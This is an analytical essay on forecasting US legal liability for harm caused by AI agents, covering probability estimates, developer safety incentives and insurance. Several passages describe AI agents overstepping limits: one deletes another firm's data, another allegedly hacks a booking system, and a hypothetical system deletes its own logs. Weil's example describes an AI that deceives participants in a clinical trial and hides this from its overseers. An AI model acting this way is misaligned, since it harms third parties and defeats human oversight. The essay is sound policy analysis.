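Excluding recorded settlements, plaintiffs won 33% of the civil cases that Lera and colleagues studied. This rate is a rough starting point for a suit over an AI agent, because the sample includes many routine claims and some of the recorded losses were probably private settlements.

The individual steps have no such statistics, so a forecaster has to estimate their probabilities from rulings in related areas of law. Rulings on app design help predict whether a court will call an agent a product, and cases about crashed databases help predict whether it will compensate for lost data. The forecaster then adjusts each estimate to fit the facts of the case. If the developer's logs show that its agents had entered other companies' systems before, the victim's chance of proving carelessness rises, but the chance that data counts as property stays the same.

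### Working through the cloud-agent case

In this example, an agent told to cut a business's cloud costs destroys $10 million of another company's data, and the victim sues the developer. The probabilities below are illustrative, and each is conditional on the victim having won on the earlier questions.

| Step | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| No immunity or free speech defence blocks the claim | 0.8 |
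| Tort law compensates this kind of loss | 0.5 |
| The agent is a product | 0.6 |
| The victim wins, if the agent is a product | 0.4 |
| The victim wins in negligence, if the agent is not a product | 0.3 |

The victim can win by two routes. The chance that the agent is a product and the victim then wins is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The chance that it isn't a product and the victim wins in negligence is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Adding these and multiplying by the first two steps gives the chance that the developer has to pay:

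0.8 × 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.144

The combined probability is about 14%, less than half the 33% base rate, mainly because the law may not allow compensation for the loss. This estimate applies only if the parties litigate to a judgment. If two-thirds of such suits settle, and the settled ones are no stronger or weaker than the rest, a newly filed suit has about a 5% chance of ending with a court ordering the developer to pay.

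Changing one input at a time shows which steps matter most.

| Change | Chance that the developer has to pay |
|---|---|
| No change | 14.4% |
| Agent is a product: 0.6 to 0.9 | 15.6% |
| No immunity or speech defence: 0.8 to 0.95 | 17.1% |
| Victim wins if the agent is a product: 0.4 to 0.6 | 19.2% |
| Tort law compensates the loss: 0.5 to 0.9, as for a physical injury | 25.9% |

On these inputs, the type of loss matters far more than whether AI is a product, which lawyers have argued about at length. Being certain that the agent is a product would raise the result to only 16%, and being certain that it isn't would lower it to 12%. The effect is small because the victim's chances are similar in product liability (40%) and negligence (30%). If the chance in negligence were only 10%, the result could range from 4% to 16%, depending on how likely the agent is to count as a product.

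The inputs are uncertain, and the first is probably too low for this case because deleting a stranger's files is neither publishing nor speech. The result ranges from about 5% with more pessimistic guesses at every step (0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, in the order of the first table) to about 31% with more optimistic ones (0.95, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4), so the last digit of 14.4% is not meaningful.

### Steps that move together

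Multiplying the probabilities goes wrong if a forecaster estimates each step separately and forgets that the same judge may decide several of them. Suppose half of the judges are receptive to suits over AI agents and half are sceptical:

| Step | Receptive judge | Sceptical judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No immunity or speech defence | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Tort law compensates the loss | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
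| Victim then wins, by either route | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| All three | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

The averages for the three steps are the same as before, but the victim's overall chance is now about 20% instead of 14%, because a victim who draws a receptive judge tends to benefit at every step. To avoid the error, a forecaster can work through the tree once for each type of judge and average the results.

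An argument that helps a plaintiff at one step can also hurt them at another. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the argument that overcame Section 230 led to the investors' defeat under a securities law.

### Several states and many judges

A forecast for one state may be wrong for another, and a national average can hide the difference. If California's courts had a 70% chance of compensating for lost data and another state's had a 20% chance, then with the other inputs unchanged, the victim's overall chance of compensation would be about 20% in California and 6% in the other state. A victim who could choose where to sue would choose California.

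Disagreement between courts also makes it risky to read much into a single ruling. After eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, similar claims were pending in nine state courts, including Florida's, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Suppose each court has a 30% chance of dismissing the main claim. If the decisions were independent, the chance that at least one court dismissed it would be 96%. OpenAI could point to that victory even if it was losing almost everywhere else. The decisions won't be fully independent, though, because the eight new suits share lawyers and contain long identical passages.

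The lawsuits in San Francisco are even more closely connected. An order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counted twelve in February 2026, and there were 33 by December 1, 2026. A ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product could affect all 33, but it would be one trial judge's opinion, so a forecast should count it once.

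This is also why ten trial court rulings may carry less weight than one from an appeals court. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that California's supreme court will eventually treat AI agents as products, and that trial judges correctly anticipate its view 60% of the time. One ruling that an agent is a product should raise the forecast to 60%. Ten independent rulings that agree would raise it to 98%. But if nine of the judges simply followed the first, their rulings add no evidence and the forecast should stay at 60%.

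If an appeals court correctly predicts how the supreme court will rule 80% of the time, its ruling alone should raise the forecast to 80%. A published ruling would also bind California's trial courts.

Contradictory decisions are likely until an appeals court rules. In April 2026 Judge Seeborg refused to pause a federal wrongful death suit against OpenAI while the state cases went ahead. According to the Daily Journal, he reasoned that claims about missing warnings depend on which risks the company knew about, and that the known risks may differ between self-harm and harm to others. State and federal judges in California could therefore soon reach different conclusions about the same chatbot.

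### Five liability paths

A forecaster may be more interested in which rule will usually decide who pays for harm caused by AI agents than in the outcome of one lawsuit. There are five main possibilities, or liability paths. The probability ranges below are rough judgements about most large US states at the end of 2030. A victim can still lose under any of these rules.

| Liability path | Physical injury | Financial loss |
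|---|---|---|
| Strict products liability | 35–45% | 5–10% |
| Negligence only | 25–35% | 25–35% |
| Broad immunity | Under 5% | Under 5% |
| Liability mainly on deployers and users | 10–20% | 40–55% |
| A statutory scheme | 5–15% | 5–15% |

On the first path, developers would be liable for defective agents without proof of carelessness. *Garcia* is the best precedent for it, and the pending suits against OpenAI may produce others. The parents in *Raine* argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. The strongest contrary evidence is Judge Kuhl's dismissal of the products claims against social media companies. The range for physical injury is lower than the worked example's 0.6 because persuading one judge is much easier than establishing a general rule in most large states.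 For financial loss, the economic loss rule would defeat many products claims anyway.

If courts decide that AI agents are services, plaintiffs will have to prove negligence. The $6 million negligence verdict against Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles, half of it punitive, shows that plaintiffs can win this way. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* applies that verdict, and a $375 million penalty against Meta in New Mexico a day earlier, to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, an insurer's suit. The New Mexico case is a weaker guide because it rested on a consumer protection statute. For physical injuries, the main evidence against this path is that judges have let products claims over apps proceed, and plaintiffs who can bring both products and negligence claims will do so. For financial losses, the obstacle is again the economic loss rule.

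Broad immunity would require courts to extend Section 230 or the First Amendment to most of what AI systems do. *Zeran*, the 1997 case about fake advertisements on America Online, is still the best precedent for this, and no appeals court has decided whether chatbot output is protected speech. But in *Bouck*, the court ruled against immunity for text that Meta's AI had written. In July 2026, Google also failed to win dismissal of activist Robby Starbuck's suit over false AI statements, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A developer whose agent takes actions instead of writing text has an even weaker claim to immunity.

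Courts could instead place most of the liability on the businesses and people who use AI agents. The Air Canada chatbot case supports this, and PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for their chatbots' mistakes. Many claims for financial losses will be similar, with customers complaining about the company they dealt with. Individual users are obvious defendants too. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Liability is also more likely to fall on a business that builds its agent on a model anyone can download, because the developer may have no control over how the business uses it.

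The evidence against it is that courts have been willing to look past the deployer, as they did with the software supplier Workday. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* asks why a small business with little technical expertise should pay if an attacker's hidden instructions take over its agent. This is a good question when a stranger is physically injured, because a jury can easily see that the developer was better placed to prevent the harm. It matters less when the victim has a contract with the business.

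On the fifth path, legislation would replace most judge-made rules. Besides the bills already before Congress, Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have also pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

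Congress's record is the best reason for doubt. Dickinson cites a list of more than 150 federal AI bills from 2023 and 2024, and none became a general liability law. Roll Call notes that Hawley's position also conflicts with that of much of his party and the White House. States can act more easily, but narrow laws such as California's AB 316 change one defence and leave the rest of tort law in place. The European Union, by contrast, has already legislated on liability to injured consumers.

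### Published forecasts and their scores

Public forecasts on AI liability are few, and most concern Section 230. In the Brier scores below, lower is better.

| Event | Forecast probability | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court rules that Section 230 does not bar most claims in *Gonzalez* | 4.4% | No | 0.002 |
| Congress removes Section 230 immunity for generative AI by January 12, 2024 | 1.3% | No | 0.0002 |
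| Congress repeals or amends Section 230 by January 20, 2025 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |

The second forecast comes from Good Judgment Open's *Will federal legislation waiving Section 230 immunity with regard to the use…* (2023). Fortune reports that Hawley introduced a bill in 2023 to waive this immunity. The third comes from *Will Section 230, ruling no liability for false or defamatory posts…* on Metaculus, another forecasting site.

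Giving all three events a 0% chance would have earned even better scores than these. The scores are evidence that Congress rarely changes such laws quickly, but they don't show that forecasters can predict a disputed ruling. The questions also drew few forecasters. The *Gonzalez* question attracted 25, compared with an average of 206 for the site's older questions.

Metaculus asked a harder question, whether a US court would order a company to pay at least $100 million before 2026 over its use of data to train an AI model. An early community forecast in *Will a US court fine, or order a company to pay…* was 10%. In October 2025, 104 forecasters put the chance at 15.5% in a later version, *Will a US court fine, or order a company to pay…* (2025). That forecast would score 0.02 if the event did not happen and 0.71 if it did. Either result would be of limited use here, because disputes over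 training data are mostly about copyright.

Scholars also make predictions, usually without numbers. *Generative AI Will Break the Internet* predicted that courts would probably deny Section 230 protection to AI systems that contribute materially to content. *Bouck* fits so far, but the prediction has no numerical probability or deadline, so nobody can give it a Brier score.

### Events to watch

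The following events should change a forecast, though some matter for only one step or one type of harm.

| Date | Event | How to adjust |
|---|---|---|
| December 9, 2026 | The EU's new product liability rules begin to apply | For products sold there from then on, treat software as a product |
| January 3, 2027 | The current Congress ends | Lower the chance of an early federal statute if the liability bills have expired |
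| March 9, 2027 | Hearing on Workday's request to break up the group of job applicants | If Workday wins, expect fewer claims against software suppliers |
| No date yet | Ruling in San Francisco on whether ChatGPT is a product | Adjust product status slightly, and more after an appeal |
| No date yet | Ruling on OpenAI's motions in the Florida State University cases | Adjust the immunity step if the judge reaches free speech |
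| No date yet | Appeal in the Los Angeles social media case | Adjust the immunity step, especially for claims about app design |
| No date yet | Appeal in *Benavides*, the Tesla Autopilot case | Adjust the forecast for physical injury and punitive damages |
| No date yet | A finding in *People v. OpenAI* on whether the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable | Adjust the chance of winning in negligence |

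In the Florida State University cases, the judge's reasons will matter as much as the result. Law360 reports the argument that OpenAI could not have known what the gunman planned. If the judge accepts it, the ruling will help developers whose users commit crimes, but it will hardly affect a case in which the agent itself went beyond its instructions.

A ruling that gets little attention may change the forecast more than one that gets a lot. If the San Francisco judge holds that ChatGPT is a product, a forecaster might raise that step in the cloud-agent case from 0.6 to 0.7, which would raise the overall chance only from 14.4% to 14.8%. A decision by a California appeals court that deleted data is damaged property would probably get much less coverage, but if it raised the chance of compensation from 0.5 to 0.8, the overall chance would rise to 23%.

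## How each outcome would change developers' safety incentives

A developer that expects to pay for the harm its agents cause has a financial reason to prevent it. According to Law360, senators made this argument in September 2026 when they called for making AI companies liable for rogue agents. The Trump administration also supports using liability to enforce AI safety, though Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflict over who pays. But under several of the likely outcomes, carelessness would not cost a developer more than care, so liability would not make it more careful.

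### The price of care and the price of carelessness

The standard model comes from Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone who might cause an accident can make it less likely by taking care, which has a cost. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises the cost of care plus the expected accident losses. A developer, however, compares the cost of care with its own expected liability:

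q × p × min(L, A)

Here p is the probability of an accident, L is the loss it causes and A is the value of the developer's assets. The developer pays the smaller of L and A, because it can't pay more than it has. The remaining factor, q, is the chance that it has to pay at all after an accident. Shavell leaves q out of his model by assuming that every liable injurer ends up in court. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, treat escaping a lawsuit as a failure of tort law alongside the inability to pay.

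Suppose a developer can spend $2 million a year on extra tests that would cut the annual chance of a $50 million loss from 10% to 2%. The expected annual loss would fall from $5 million to $1 million, so society would save $4 million for the $2 million spent. Whether the developer runs the tests depends on the liability rule.

| | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Expected liability without the tests | q × $5 million | q × $5 million |
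| Expected liability with the tests | q × $1 million | Nothing |
| Chance of paying (q) at which the tests are worthwhile | Above 0.5 | Above 0.4 |

Negligence gives developers the stronger incentive to run the tests here because doing so frees them from liability entirely. Under strict liability, they must still pay for accidents the tests don't prevent.

The example assumes that the developer knows these probabilities, has no insurance, and cares about its average costs but not about risk. It also assumes that the developer runs either all of the tests or none, that the victim can't prevent the accident, and that a court applying negligence never makes a mistake. Finally, it assumes that q is the same whether or not the developer runs the tests, and that customers don't punish the developer for an accident.

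In the cloud-agent case, the illustrative chance that the developer would have to pay after a trial was about 14%, or 26% if the law treated the loss like a physical injury. With those values of q, the tests would save a strictly liable developer only about $0.6 million or $1 million, so the threat of damages alone would not lead it to run them. Settlements change little if they roughly match what the developer would expect to lose at trial. The incentive is even weaker when some victims never sue.

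### Developers that can't pay

A defendant is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court could award. Suppose the developer in the example has assets of $15 million and is certain to face a claim after an accident (q = 1). The tests reduce its expected payments by $1.2 million under strict liability (8% of its assets) and by $1.5 million under negligence (10%). Both amounts are less than the $2 million the tests cost. The developer would run the tests only if its assets exceeded $25 million under strict liability or $20 million under negligence.

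Shavell proves a more general version of this. Under strict liability, an injurer with very few assets takes no care, and above some level its care rises with its assets. Under negligence, an injurer starts taking the best level of care while its assets are still smaller than the loss it might cause. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* ranks the two rules the opposite way when care costs money rather than effort. The distinction hardly matters in this example. Paying for the tests out of its assets leaves the developer with less to lose in court, but lowers the asset threshold under strict liability only from $25 million to $24.5 million.

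Dari Mattiacci (2003) points out that the type of precaution can matter more. An access limit that left the annual chance of an accident at 10% but reduced the loss from $50 million to $15 million would save society an expected $3.5 million a year. A developer with $15 million in assets would gain nothing from it, because either accident would cost it everything it has. Small developers therefore have especially little reason to invest in containing the damage.

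By contrast, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover, according to Trout (2025) in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. It was less clear that start-ups could, because much of their value lay in staff and ideas, which a bankruptcy court can't easily sell. The leading start-ups have since grown enormously, so their 2025 figures are out of date, but Character.AI's bankruptcy suggests that the point about assets still holds.

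Many smaller companies build services on other developers' models. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services whose providers often have little money and limit their liability by contract. Their customers also lack the legal help needed to sue, so both q and A are low.

Greater liability may even encourage a large company to hand risky work to a nearly insolvent one. But *Liability and organizational choice* points out that such a firm takes less care, and the additional accidents may create more liability than the larger company avoids. An AI developer that can still expect to be sued therefore has some reason to choose well-funded partners.

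### How much to use an agent

A developer also decides how many agents to run and which jobs to give them. Under negligence law, victims bear the losses from accidents that reasonable care doesn't prevent, so the developer can ignore those losses, which are $1 million a year in the example, when making these decisions.

Suppose the agents are worth $2.6 million a year before the cost of testing. With the tests, running the agents costs society $3 million a year ($2 million for testing and $1 million in accidents), so the developer should not run them. Under negligence, it would run them anyway because it makes $0.6 million after paying for the tests. Under strict liability with q = 1, it would lose $0.4 million and stop. But a strictly liable developer with only $15 million would run the agents without the tests, expect to pay $1.5 million in damages and keep $1.1 million, while society would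 lose $2.4 million a year.

A negligence rule can make each agent safer, but it gives the developer no reason to use fewer agents. This is the best economic argument for strict liability when careful testing can't remove the danger.

### Uncertain standards

Nobody yet knows what a court will consider reasonable care for an AI agent. Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that this uncertainty can lead to too little care or too much. A careless defendant may escape liability, which weakens the incentive to be careful. But a careful defendant may still be held liable, so it may take extra precautions to reduce that risk.

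The table applies their argument to the example, assuming that every victim sues and the developer can pay in full.

| Chance of losing without the tests | Chance of losing with the tests | Expected cost without the tests | Expected cost with the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $5 million | $2 million |
| 90% | 50% | $4.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 45% | 30% | $2.25 million | $2.3 million |

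If courts let enough careless developers escape liability, as in the last row, skipping the tests becomes slightly cheaper than running them. In the middle row, the developer runs the tests but still expects to pay $500,000 in damages. It might then pay $400,000 for an outside certificate that lowers its chance of losing from 50% to 5% but does nothing for safety, because the certificate saves it $450,000 in expected damages.

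Clearer standards would reduce both problems. But they could also keep safety practice from improving beyond what they require, since a developer that meets them gains little by doing more.

### Multiplying the damages

If injurers pay only some of the time, a court could make them pay more when it holds them liable. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in *Punitive Damages* (1998) for multiplying the harm by 1/q, where q is the probability that the injurer has to pay. If a developer has to pay after one accident in four, the damages for a $50 million loss should be $200 million. The tests then save a strictly liable developer 0.25 × 8% × $200 million, or $4 million, the same amount they save society.

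The method fails if the developer doesn't have $200 million. It also needs a reasonable estimate of q, since lowering q from 0.25 to 0.1 raises the multiplier from 4 to 10. It best suits harm that is hard to trace, such as damage by an agent that deletes its own logs. It can't help when victims lose in court because the law doesn't compensate their type of loss, since a court that rejects a claim awards no damages to multiply.

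American courts rarely award punitive damages on this basis. They usually require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional.

### Charging for a catastrophe that didn't happen

Multiplying damages cannot make a developer pay for a disaster that would bankrupt it or stop the courts from working. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such disasters. It proposes collecting the money earlier, by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident suggests that the same system could have caused a catastrophe.

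*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces them and hides this from its human overseers. The drug harms 100 participants, each of whom suffers a $100,000 loss, for a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million.

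Even $2 billion may be too little, because it matches the risk only if every use of such a system leads to a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten did, the award would have to be $20 billion for developers to face the full expected cost, and fewer of them could pay it.

The legal obstacles are serious too. The punitive award in the example is 200 times the compensation, and it would not require anyone to have acted maliciously or recklessly. There is also little precedent for basing punitive damages on risks that never materialised. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* says there is none, but in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million punitive award on $19,000 of damages, partly because of the harm TXO's scheme could have caused. However, TXO had acted in bad faith, and the potential victim was the company that sued.

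Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung give tort law a smaller role, filling gaps until regulation arrives. They doubt that it can handle very large harms and worry that strict liability would hold back innovation, that courts would adapt too slowly, and that some developers would ignore the legal risk. Weil replies that strict liability discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise research that benefits the public. Legislatures could announce the rules before an accident and require insurance, so that a cautious insurer would have to approve an overconfident developer's plans.

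Weil also points out that regulators, like juries, have to estimate the risk of catastrophe, and must do so before seeing how a system fails. This is a good answer to the complaint that juries can't calculate such risks. But a regulator can revise a bad estimate the following year, whereas a jury's mistake may put a company out of business.

The most difficult objection is that a catastrophe might happen without smaller accidents first. Weil accepts that developers who expected this would have little to fear from the proposal. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger danger. Weil would therefore award the extra damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the small accident also reduce the risk of catastrophe. This limit helps in principle, but the jury would have to estimate another uncertain quantity.

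In a February 2026 talk at Harvard College, Weil still combined strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance (Harvard College, 2026). An ordinary products liability ruling would bring neither punitive damages nor compulsory insurance, so a victory for plaintiffs would not necessarily make developers pay for catastrophic risks.

### What each liability path rewards

Each of the five liability paths would make different precautions profitable.

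| Liability path | What it mainly rewards | What it may distort |
|---|---|---|
| Strict products liability | Testing, access limits and safer default settings | Developers may withhold open models or useful services |
| Negligence only | Recognised safety practices, monitoring and proof of both | Developers may avoid learning about dangers, or add warnings instead of fixing them |
| Broad immunity | Whatever customers and regulators demand | Developers may neglect harm to strangers |
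| Liability mainly on deployers and users | Limits on each agent's access, human approval and protective contract terms | Developers may leave flaws that only they can fix |
| A statutory scheme | The steps that the statute lists, such as reporting incidents | Developers may do only what the statute requires |

Products liability in American courts is weaker than strict liability in Shavell's model because the plaintiff must still prove a defect. Weil argues that only true strict liability gives developers a reason to look for precautions that nobody has yet invented. Dickinson adds that strict liability could reduce litigation costs and help victims when an AI system is too complex for them to identify anyone's fault, but notes that tort law has mostly not adopted it.

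Negligence liability may discourage developers from learning about their systems' risks. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) warns that companies might avoid finding out what their models say if liability depends on knowledge, and that even under negligence they might prefer adding standard warnings to improving accuracy. A jury may consider it careless for a developer never to test its agents, so developers are more likely to test but record less.

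Yao's proposal to hold missing logs against whoever should have kept them would give developers a reason to keep logs, even if they expect some to be embarrassing. The European Union's presumption of a defect when a company fails to disclose evidence would have the same effect.

The developer of an open model, which anyone can download and change, can't monitor every copy, restrict access or withdraw the model after an accident. If courts made the developer pay for harm caused by modified copies, it might stop publishing models, and outside researchers would lose access to them. But if courts always excused the developer for such harm, a company could reduce its liability by releasing a dangerous model openly instead of running it on its own servers.

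Liability on deployers can still make developers more careful if deployers know which models are safer. Suppose a $2 million improvement would prevent $4 million of losses across 1,000 business customers. It would save each customer $4,000 on average, so the developer could raise its price by $3,000 and both would gain. But a customer that can't tell whether the improvement works won't pay for it, and one with no assets to lose in a lawsuit has little reason to.

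Immunity would weaken safety incentives least when the people at risk are customers who can take their business elsewhere. Trout similarly argues that competition encourages safety more for accidents that harm a product's buyers than for those that harm outsiders. The victim in the cloud-agent case never chose the agent, so the prospect of losing customers would be a much weaker deterrent for the developer.

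A statute can require useful steps that liability might discourage. California's SB 53, which Yao also discusses, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, even though a plaintiff might later use a report against them. A rule that applies to every competitor also reduces the risk that a developer will fall behind by doing more safety work. Anthropic told investors that additional safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

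### What happened when liability changed

There are no good studies yet of how liability affects AI developers. Research on other industries suggests that companies and professionals respond to liability, though not always by becoming safer.

In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared American manufacturers' liability costs with their research spending and new products. At the average level, liability costs raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%, but very high costs reduced innovation. Firms facing different liability costs also differ in other ways, so the comparison is less reliable than an experiment.

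*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, documents a clearer case of harm to innovation. Around 1990, a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each implant. Suppliers became reluctant to sell to implant makers. Galasso and Luo found that implant patents then fell by about 36% relative to patents for other medical technologies, while the suppliers' own patenting did not fall significantly.

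Something similar could happen with AI. If a small company builds an agent on a large developer's model and then goes bankrupt, people harmed by the agent will probably sue the developer. The developer might respond by refusing to sell to companies in risky fields such as medicine. Unlike DuPont, though, an AI developer supplies the most important part of the product and can often make it safer.

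Malpractice law offers better evidence of how liability affects care, because states have changed it at different times. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied elderly heart patients treated in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Reforms that directly reduced liability, such as caps on damages, lowered hospital spending by 5% to 9% with no substantial effect on deaths or complications, which suggests that some of the treatment doctors had provided for fear of lawsuits did little good.

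Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber reached a similar result with a different method in *Defensive Medicine* (2019). Active-duty soldiers could not sue over treatment in military hospitals, but their families could, and soldiers treated in civilian hospitals could too. By comparing these groups, they found that immunity from suit reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

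*The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black, 2022) found contrary evidence in five states that capped damages between 2003 and 2005. Preventable injuries in hospitals gradually became more common there than in states without new caps. Deaths, which the earlier studies examined, may be too rare and have too many other causes to reveal such changes. Doctors also usually have insurance that charges careful and careless doctors similar prices, so damages affect them less directly than they affect AI developers.

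Liability may also affect how careful victims and users are. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok studied small aircraft in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012). Under a 1994 law, manufacturers stopped being liable for most accidents once a plane was 18 years old. Accidents became less likely after planes passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. Shifting all liability for AI agents to developers could have the opposite effect, making deployers less careful about what they let agents do.

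AI companies have changed their products after lawsuits. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, and the same week the company announced new safety features, including a message directing users who mentioned self-harm to a suicide prevention line. A year later it said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT about a week after Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025, and introduced them the following month.

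The timing suggests that lawsuits may have prompted these changes, but government pressure was also growing. Federal regulators began an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and California passed its law on them in October, both before Character.AI announced the age restriction. The changes also mostly concerned features that a plaintiff could easily point to in court, so they provide little evidence about whether a developer would spend more on less visible work, such as testing how agents behave when unmonitored.

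### Insurers withdraw from AI risks

A developer with liability insurance may take less care because the insurer pays for accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers can reduce it by inspecting developers, leaving them to pay part of each loss, or charging careless ones more.

In 2025, insurance brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI accidents seen so far, according to Trout. Few policies mentioned AI, and courts tend to interpret ambiguous wording in the customer's favour. But insurers had begun adding exclusions. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses for generative AI. One excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury. The third excludes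 bodily injury and property damage from products a business has sold or work it has finished.

By August 2026 there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). No insurer with an ordinary state license offered a replacement for the missing cover. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions have also spread to professional liability policies. Yet most insurers' policies still don't mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026), so customers may not learn whether they are covered until they make a claim.

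Insurers do not seem to be reacting to large losses. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that there had been "very limited claim activity to date". Doyle also warned that broad exclusions could cause confusion. Brokers earn money by arranging insurance, but his warning is reasonable because it will become harder to tell whether AI caused a loss as businesses use it for more of their work.

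A wealthy business without insurance has more reason to limit its AI agents, because it would pay for an accident itself. A business with little money may ignore the risk, leaving the victim to seek compensation from the developer. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries that businesses will adopt AI more slowly. Slower adoption is a loss if insurers are avoiding safe uses because they lack data, but not if the risks exceed the benefits.

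### When compulsory insurance helps

A legislature could require developers to buy insurance, as most states do for drivers. Shavell shows that such a requirement can improve or reduce care, depending on what the insurer can observe.

Suppose the developer in the testing example has $30 million and strict liability applies with q = 1. Without insurance, it runs the tests because they cost $2 million and cut its expected liability by 8% of $30 million, or $2.4 million. The law then requires it to buy $50 million of cover. If the insurer can check whether the tests were run, a fair premium is $1 million with them and $5 million without them, so the developer keeps testing, and victims can collect their full losses. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way, so the developer saves $2 million by stopping the tests, which raises the chance of an accident from 2% to 10%.

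Car insurance may have a similar effect. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied the 50 states and Washington, D.C., from 1970 to 1998. They concluded that laws requiring insurance led more drivers to have it, and that the additional insurance led to more deaths. An AI insurer might do better than a car insurer because it could test a model itself and require access to logs, but it would have to repeat the tests whenever the developer changed the model.

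Lawmakers could instead require developers to hold a minimum level of assets, one of the remedies that Shavell (2005) examines. But that would exclude some small developers that could cover their expected losses but not the worst accident. A developer whose agents cause $100,000 of expected losses a year might be worth having even if it could never pay a $20 million judgment.

### The nuclear precedent

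American nuclear power had a similar insurance problem at the start. Utilities were reluctant to build reactors without affordable cover, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The act required operators to carry insurance, directed liability to them and capped the total they would owe. The government covered some of the loss above the insured amount. Insurers shared the risk through a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers. Since 1975, operators have also had to help pay for a serious accident at any American plant, which gives each a reason to care about the others' safety.

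The pool inspects reactors and charges more for those it considers riskier. Trout notes that the pool's ratings correlate with regulators' reports. In a 1981 study, researchers used insurance prices to infer a rate of about one case of serious reactor damage in every 400 years of operation. The official estimate was one in 20,000. A later review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. The comparison may unfairly favor the insurers, since the official estimate dates from 1975 and the study appeared two years after the Three Mile Island accident.

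Trout proposes requiring major AI developers to carry substantial insurance against specific catastrophes, preferably through a shared insurer that could also fund safety research. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which could benefit from such a requirement, but the proposal leaves out routine accidents, for which Trout thinks ordinary markets work reasonably well.

Weil objects to copying the limit on nuclear operators' liability, which gives victims a reliable source of money but removes the operator's incentive to prevent losses above the limit. That may be acceptable for nuclear power, because regulators know how to make a reactor safe. Nobody knows how to do the same for AI systems of any capability, so Weil wants developers to bear the cost of the worst outcomes too. Both proposals would still make a developer persuade an insurer before taking a catastrophic risk.

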